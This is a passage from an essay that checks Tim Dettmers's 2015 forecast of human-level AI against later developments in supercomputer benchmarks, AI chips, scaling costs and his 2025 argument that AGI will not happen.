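His caution about games holds up better. He said that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at Go, was good only for that game, and that success at the video games Quake and StarCraft would show more clearly where the field was going. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top rank of StarCraft II players in 2019, but it too could play only one game. Much of the later progress towards general ability came from training on text.

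Dettmers's last example was a robot arm that captures a chess piece and sets it beside the board. He said that current technology could not do this for all pieces, positions and angles. Cynthia Matuszek and colleagues had already built a robot that could do much of this. Their robot, described in *Gambit* (2011), played chess against people on ordinary boards with unmarked pieces. Handling objects of all kinds is still much harder than handling chess pieces. In 2025, Physical Intelligence showed a robot, run by its π0.5 model, that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen, though not always on the first attempt. In his essay that December, Dettmers called sewing sleeves onto a T-shirt an unsolved problem and argued that data from the physical world costs too much to collect.

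AI's results in mathematics fit least well with Dettmers's picture of narrow tools. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. They wrote full proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. The same kind of model also writes prose and computer code.

### Machines that improve machines

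A singularity in Dettmers's sense requires only that intelligent machines design more intelligent ones. Scott LeGrand, a commenter, suggested that this might take much less computation than a human brain performs. An octopus can plan and solve problems with about 500 million neurons, and LeGrand estimated that approximating one would take about a fortieth of Dettmers's figure for a human. Dettmers replied that specialists of that kind could not teach one another. He argued that a machine would have to understand engineering, chemistry, politics and much else to build its own successors, so it would need a large share of the brain's computing power.

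Another commenter, Paul, objected that AI need not do everything on its own if it speeds up the people who work with it. Dettmers accepted this and said he had been thinking in black and white. He wrote that the world would be on the verge of a singularity once powerful but generally sub-human AIs became cheap enough for many people, or at least companies such as Google, to run in large numbers. He expected that to take considerable time.

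Cost is already less of an obstacle. In January 2026, Dettmers wrote that he had given his students access, at 1% of the usual price, to models about as capable as the best. Models have also begun to help train other models. For the coding agents he described that month, Dettmers and his colleagues told a language model that a piece of correct code contained a bug. The model looked for something to improve, and they trained a second model on the record of its work. He reports that on a private collection of code, the second model can match or outperform the first after a couple of days of training on one GPU. Google DeepMind reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that a system built on its Gemini models had found a faster way to do one of the calculations used to train Gemini, which cut the training time by 1%.

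Here machines are helping to improve machines, though people still choose the goals and do much of the work. The process is not yet a runaway one, and Dettmers argued in his 2025 essay that it could not become one because each further step of progress takes exponentially more resources. He concluded that even a superintelligence would fill gaps in what AI can do without extending its limits. Unlike his earlier argument, this objection does not depend on how much the brain computes.

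### A stricter definition of AGI

In a 2020 comment, Dettmers defined AGI more explicitly, as human-level intelligence that makes no "silly" mistakes and responds as reasonably as a competent person would. He thought AGI in this sense would be impossible on ordinary computers. Under a looser definition, which allowed stupid mistakes and only required a system to solve problems better than people on average, he largely agreed with the forecast of Ethan, another participant in the discussion. Much of his disagreement with other forecasters was therefore about the definition.

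Current systems do not meet the strict version. METR's measure counts tasks that models complete only half the time, and few employers would call a person with that success rate competent. In his January 2026 guide to agents, Dettmers wrote that agents left to work alone until they reach a solution produce results too poor for most purposes.

In 2025, Dettmers added that true AGI must also be able to do economically useful physical work. No current system comes close to doing the full range of that work. But he argued that this gap hardly matters in practice, because specialised machines already run factories and most of the remaining jobs, such as unloading a dishwasher, are not worth automating. If so, AI could fall short of his definition of AGI indefinitely and still take over much of the research that produces better AI.

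## Whether computers can supply the computation

If the brain performs 10^21 operations per second and AI needs as many, the date of human-level AI depends on when computers become that fast. Dettmers took the fastest supercomputer of 2015, the Chinese Tianhe-2, and calculated how many times its speed would have to double.

His answer depends heavily on how one measures speed. The TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, uses LINPACK, which tests arithmetic on large, dense grids of numbers. Tianhe-2 scored about 34 petaflops on it (a petaflop is 10^15 FLOP/s). Dettmers thought LINPACK overstated the useful speed of machines with fast processors and slow connections. He preferred a newer test, HPCG, which solves equations whose coefficients are mostly zero, as in many physics simulations. The processor does little arithmetic with each number it fetches, so the score depends mainly on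 how fast the machine moves data. Tianhe-2 scored 0.58 petaflops on HPCG, less than 2% of its LINPACK score.

Dettmers expected deep learning to run more slowly still. When many GPUs train one model together, they have to keep exchanging updates to its parameters, and on a slow network each added computer can make training slower. He had built such systems himself. He also named several obstacles to faster growth:

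- **Networks:** links had just reached 100 gigabits per second, and their speed doubled only about every three years.
- **Memory:** fetching a number already took longer than calculating with it. Stacking memory chips would help, but he knew of nothing to follow that.
- **Power:** Tianhe-2 drew 24 megawatts, which cost about $23 million a year.
- **Factories:** a chip plant cost $9 billion, and the price rose by 7–10% a year.
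- **Atoms:** he expected electrons to start leaking through the thin barriers in circuits in 2016 or 2017, and transistors to shrink to little more than a handful of atoms from around 2025.

### The forecast

Going from 0.58×10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s means multiplying by about 1.7 million, which takes 21 doublings. Dettmers gave three dates for this, and each implies a score for 2026:

| Time per doubling | Year of reaching 10^21 | Implied HPCG score in 2026 |
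|---|---|---|
| about 1 year | 2037 | more than 800 petaflops |
| 1.8 years | 2053 | about 40 petaflops |
| 3 years | 2078 | about 7 petaflops |

Dettmers attributed the first date to Moore's law, but it requires 21 doublings in 22 years, or about one a year. Moore's law usually means a doubling every two years, which would give 2057. The middle rate is his figure for growth over the previous 60 years. He thought the slowest rate might be the most accurate, because networks improved at that pace and would soon hold everything else back.

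All three dates fall in this century, although Dettmers opened the post by calling a singularity this century unlikely. He suggested that a date after 2100 "might be not too far off" because deep learning ran more slowly than HPCG and his figure for the brain was a lower bound, but he did not calculate how many years either point would add to 2078. In his conclusion he went back to dates after 2080. Someone who accepted all his numbers and allowed another ten years for software would still expect human-level AI before 2100.

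### Supercomputers since 2015

The HPCG leader in November 2026 was LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that scored 22 petaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That is about 38 times Tianhe-2's score, or one doubling every 2.1 years. At that rate, a supercomputer would reach 10^21 flops in about 2059.

Most of this growth came before the end of 2020, by which time Japan's Fugaku had reached 16 petaflops. Scores had doubled about every 13 months until then, close to the fastest of the three rates. The record has since risen by less than half, and Fugaku was still third in June 2026, in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). At the pace since 2020, the remaining doublings would take nearly two centuries.

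Dettmers was therefore right that growth in supercomputer performance would slow. He also cited experts who expected no exascale computer (10^18 operations per second) before 2020. In 2022, Frontier became the first machine to officially pass that mark on the LINPACK benchmark, and TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that five have now done so.

But the fastest hardware no longer goes mainly into supercomputers. Shilov reported in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) that the November 2026 ranking had only 27 new entries, the fewest in its history, while AI data centres took the new chips. LineShine has no GPUs or other accelerators, partly because United States export controls kept them from its builders. HPCG scores fairly test the forecast as Dettmers wrote it, but they leave out most of the computers that now run AI.

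### The target on AI chips

Nvidia's H100, a GPU for AI that came out in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A million of them have a combined peak speed of:

10^6 × 10^15 = 10^21 FLOP/s

翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, a Chinese news report on the ranking, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI chips now equal more than 15 million H100s. Five American cloud companies controlled about 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they hold that share of the 15 million, they average the equivalent of 2.1 million H100s each. At least one of them has therefore passed 10^21 at peak, and would have done so even if the total were half as large.

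A single site has probably passed it too. It would need 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which reach about 2.5×10^15 each. With their share of the servers and cooling, the chips would draw roughly 700 to 800 megawatts, and Epoch AI expected the first data centres of about a gigawatt to open during 2026. Such a site would use more than 30 million times as much power as a brain, but Dettmers forecast when computers would reach the brain's speed, regardless of their efficiency.

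These are peak speeds, and large training runs often achieve only about 20% of them, according to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025). At that rate, a company would need the equivalent of five million H100s to sustain 10^21 operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If a company with the equivalent of 2.1 million H100s increased its total computing power that fast, it would reach five million in about a year, roughly a decade before Dettmers's earliest date.

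The chips would also have to work on one problem together, as the cells of a brain do. A cloud company's chips sit in many places and serve millions of separate customers. If the training run for Grok 4 took three months, it averaged about 6×10^19 operations per second, a sixteenth of the target.

LINPACK and HPCG also use 64-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about 15 times more slowly than 16-bit ones. High precision matters in physics simulations, where small errors build up, but neural networks work well with lower precision. Brains are also imprecise. J R, a commenter on the 2015 post, pointed out that a neuron does not always give the same output for the same input. Since the forecast is about AI, 16-bit arithmetic is the fairer comparison.

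AI chips fall far short of the target on HPCG. A new South Korean supercomputer that uses Nvidia's GH200, a close relative of the H100, scored 4.29 petaflops with about 8,500 chips. Even if connecting them caused no loss of performance, a million such chips would reach only about 5×10^17 flops, one two-thousandth of the target.

The two results differ so much because deep learning is mostly dense arithmetic. When a computer multiplies two grids of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers, it uses each number 10,000 times, so it can do a lot of work for each number it fetches. In the main step of HPCG, it uses each coefficient only once before fetching another. HPCG therefore understates the speed available for deep learning, although Dettmers wrote that it overstated it. Training runs reach about 20% of peak speed, while HPCG scores are around 1% of LINPACK scores. HPCG might be a better benchmark for a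 detailed simulation of the brain, because most pairs of neurons are not connected, but Dettmers was forecasting AI "based on deep learning".

### What the forecast left out

Dettmers was right about some of the obstacles. The fastest standard network links went from 100 gigabits per second in 2015 to 800 in about 2025. That is three doublings in ten years, slightly slower than the rate he gave. Engineers got around this limit by connecting dozens of GPUs in a rack with much faster links and by giving each GPU more work between exchanges of data.

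Memory bandwidth improved more than Dettmers expected, rising about 24-fold between Nvidia's Titan X of 2015 and its Blackwell chips, mostly because of the stacked memory he had mentioned. Arithmetic speed rose more than 300-fold over the same period, so his broader point that memory was falling behind still holds. Transistors have not shrunk to a handful of atoms. Names such as "3-nanometre" refer to a manufacturing process, and the main parts of a transistor are considerably larger.

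J R argued in 2015 that chips designed for neural networks would change the outlook. A year later, he cited a start-up that promised a deep learning chip capable of 55 trillion operations per second, and asked whether the forecast was still so certain. Dettmers replied, "That might indeed be the future," but did not change the forecast. Google was already using its own specialised chip, the TPU, and in 2017 Nvidia began to build circuits for multiplying grids of numbers into its GPUs.

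Dettmers was more sceptical of neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons in hardware. When a reader suggested IBM's TrueNorth, he answered that it misread 15% of handwritten digits, a higher error rate than that of very simple methods. Neuromorphic chips have remained niche.

Dettmers also knew about low-precision arithmetic. He told Carlos Perez, another commenter, that existing hardware could not use it efficiently, but that Nvidia's next GPUs would support 16-bit numbers. At the end of the forecast he asks, "Are we prepared to pay the costs?", but his three growth rates don't include an estimate of how much more companies might pay.

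Tianhe-2 had a peak speed of 55 petaflops and cost about $390 million. A million H100s, with their servers, networks and buildings, might cost $40 billion and would have about 18,000 times the peak speed. By a rough calculation, higher spending accounts for a factor of about 100 and lower-precision numbers for about 15, leaving only about 12 for everything else, including better chips. Dettmers was too pessimistic about the total increase in speed, but much less so about how quickly hardware itself would improve.

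### "Physically impossible"

In 2020, Dettmers took a stronger position in comments on the online forum LessWrong. He wrote that AGI, by which he meant human-level intelligence that makes no silly mistakes, was "physically impossible with classical computers". He said his opinion had not changed since the 2015 post, but that post had given dates by which ordinary computers might match the brain.

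His reasons were now almost entirely physical. Circuits cannot be smaller than atoms, and a chip can shed only so much heat per square centimetre. Printing finer circuits produces more defects. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which limits the useful size of a cluster, and larger on-chip memories are slower. He expected computers to hit all these limits within a couple of years. "Two orders of magnitude of additional capability are realistic", he wrote, and anything beyond that was wishful thinking. He did not think growing a brain artificially would help, because engineers would have to understand and arrange its proteins, and the instruments are too large to measure so many tiny, closely packed things.

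Dettmers did not define capability, which makes the limit hard to test. If he meant the speed of computers, a reader's objection is strong: the fastest machines already performed about 10^18 operations per second, only three orders of magnitude short of 10^21. Dettmers allowed for two orders of magnitude of improvement and said networks designed to spread better across many chips would add one or two more. By his own figures, classical computers could come close to the target or pass it.

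The computation used to train AI models has already grown by more than two orders of magnitude. OpenAI used about 3×10^23 operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, and training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 1,600 times as many. Dettmers had argued that slow networks would prevent clusters from making up for the limits of individual chips, but the growth came from larger clusters and longer training runs as well as faster chips.

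The only route he still saw was quantum computing, which uses quantum states to solve some problems much faster than ordinary computers can. He had told a commenter on the 2015 post that quantum computers would not speed up deep learning significantly, because they could accelerate only some of its steps. By 2020 he had changed his mind and thought their power might be growing double-exponentially, meaning that the growth rate rises exponentially.

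For Dettmers, the outcome then depended on error correction, the extra work needed to protect fragile quantum states. If that work grew exponentially, quantum computers would be useless for AI. If it grew more slowly, they could overtake ordinary computers in 2035 and be vastly more powerful by 2037, although feeding them enough data would be hard. He put the probability of AGI at zero if quantum computing failed. On a friend's advice, he moved the remaining probability on his graph to after 2100.

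### One or two more years of scaling

In his December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers no longer uses the figure of 10^21 and argues instead from the difficulty of moving information. As transistors shrink, arithmetic becomes more efficient much faster than memory does, so memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip. He writes that designers could easily put 10^19 FLOP/s on one chip, but could not supply data fast enough to make use of it. He considers the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, close to the physical optimum for combining nearby and distant information.

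Steady improvement in AI takes exponentially more computation. For years GPUs also improved exponentially, so steady progress cost a roughly steady amount of money. Dettmers argues that GPUs stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. After that, manufacturers added features that each give a one-time gain, such as special circuits for multiplying matrices, faster stacked memory, and a move from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. With those used up, costs have to grow exponentially, and he gives scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years". He expects that improvements in how racks of GPUs work together will run out in 2026 or 2027.

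Dettmers knows computer hardware far better than he knew neurons. His research on how few bits a model's parameters need influenced the design of Blackwell chips, and he left that research field in 2024 partly because he saw diminishing returns in it. Numbers that have shrunk from 16 bits to 4 can be halved in length only twice more. Dettmers calls each improvement a one-off, but that does not show that no more will come. In 2015 he knew of nothing after stacked memory that would raise memory performance, and several of the features on his list arrived later.

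The most direct reply came within a week from Dan Fu, who leads Together AI's work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs. According to Together AI's summary of his *Yes, AGI Can Happen*, Fu accepts that there are real constraints but argues that today's systems are far from their limits. Training often uses about 20% of a chip's peak speed, and inference often uses less than 10%. Training with 4-bit numbers could bring a further gain. Developers had also trained existing models on older chips, so those models did not yet show the effect of clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs.

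Fu's figures show that scaling had more room in the near term than Dettmers allowed, but the room is limited. Going from 20% to full utilisation would give a factor of five, and no real program reaches 100%. Much of the speed goes unused because chips sit idle while they wait for data, which is the problem Dettmers describes. The two debated in January 2026, and The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) described Dettmers as stressing memory movement and Fu as stressing the performance still to be gained.

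In his guide to AI agents that same month, Dettmers warned that people who could not use agents would struggle to find a good job. This is consistent with his essay, which says AI will create value by spreading through the economy even if the best models stop improving. He also argued that people would keep directing agents because of a physical limit, the finite number of GPUs. Even agents that could do everything could not do it all at once, so someone has to choose what they work on.

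### The forecast after one year

One of Dettmers's two years has now passed. In late 2025 he suggested that Google's then-latest Gemini model might mark the start of a plateau, but the models released in 2026 were clearly better at programming, mathematics and long tasks. Making models larger is only one source of progress. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists three others in *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (2025, updated October 2026): training models to reason, giving them longer to think, and building software that lets them carry out multi-step tasks. All three use computation, but they can improve a model without making it larger.

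The evidence on chips is more favourable to Dettmers. A Blackwell GPU is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers, but it uses two pieces of silicon, each about as large as the single piece in an H100, so the gain for the same area is only about 25%. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its next chip, Rubin, would have nearly three times Blackwell's memory bandwidth. That is a large improvement in the part Dettmers considers most important, though he had named better memory as one of the few advances still to come.

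Growth in the number of chips does not contradict Dettmers's claim about their cost. If a dollar bought no more computation from one year to the next, companies that wanted to add 2.5 times as much each year would have to multiply their spending by 2.5 each year, or by ten every two and a half years. 80,000 Hours also expects this growth to end, since investment in computing power cannot keep rising at current rates much beyond 2030. Dettmers is probably right that scaling at this pace will stop, but his date looks about three years too early.
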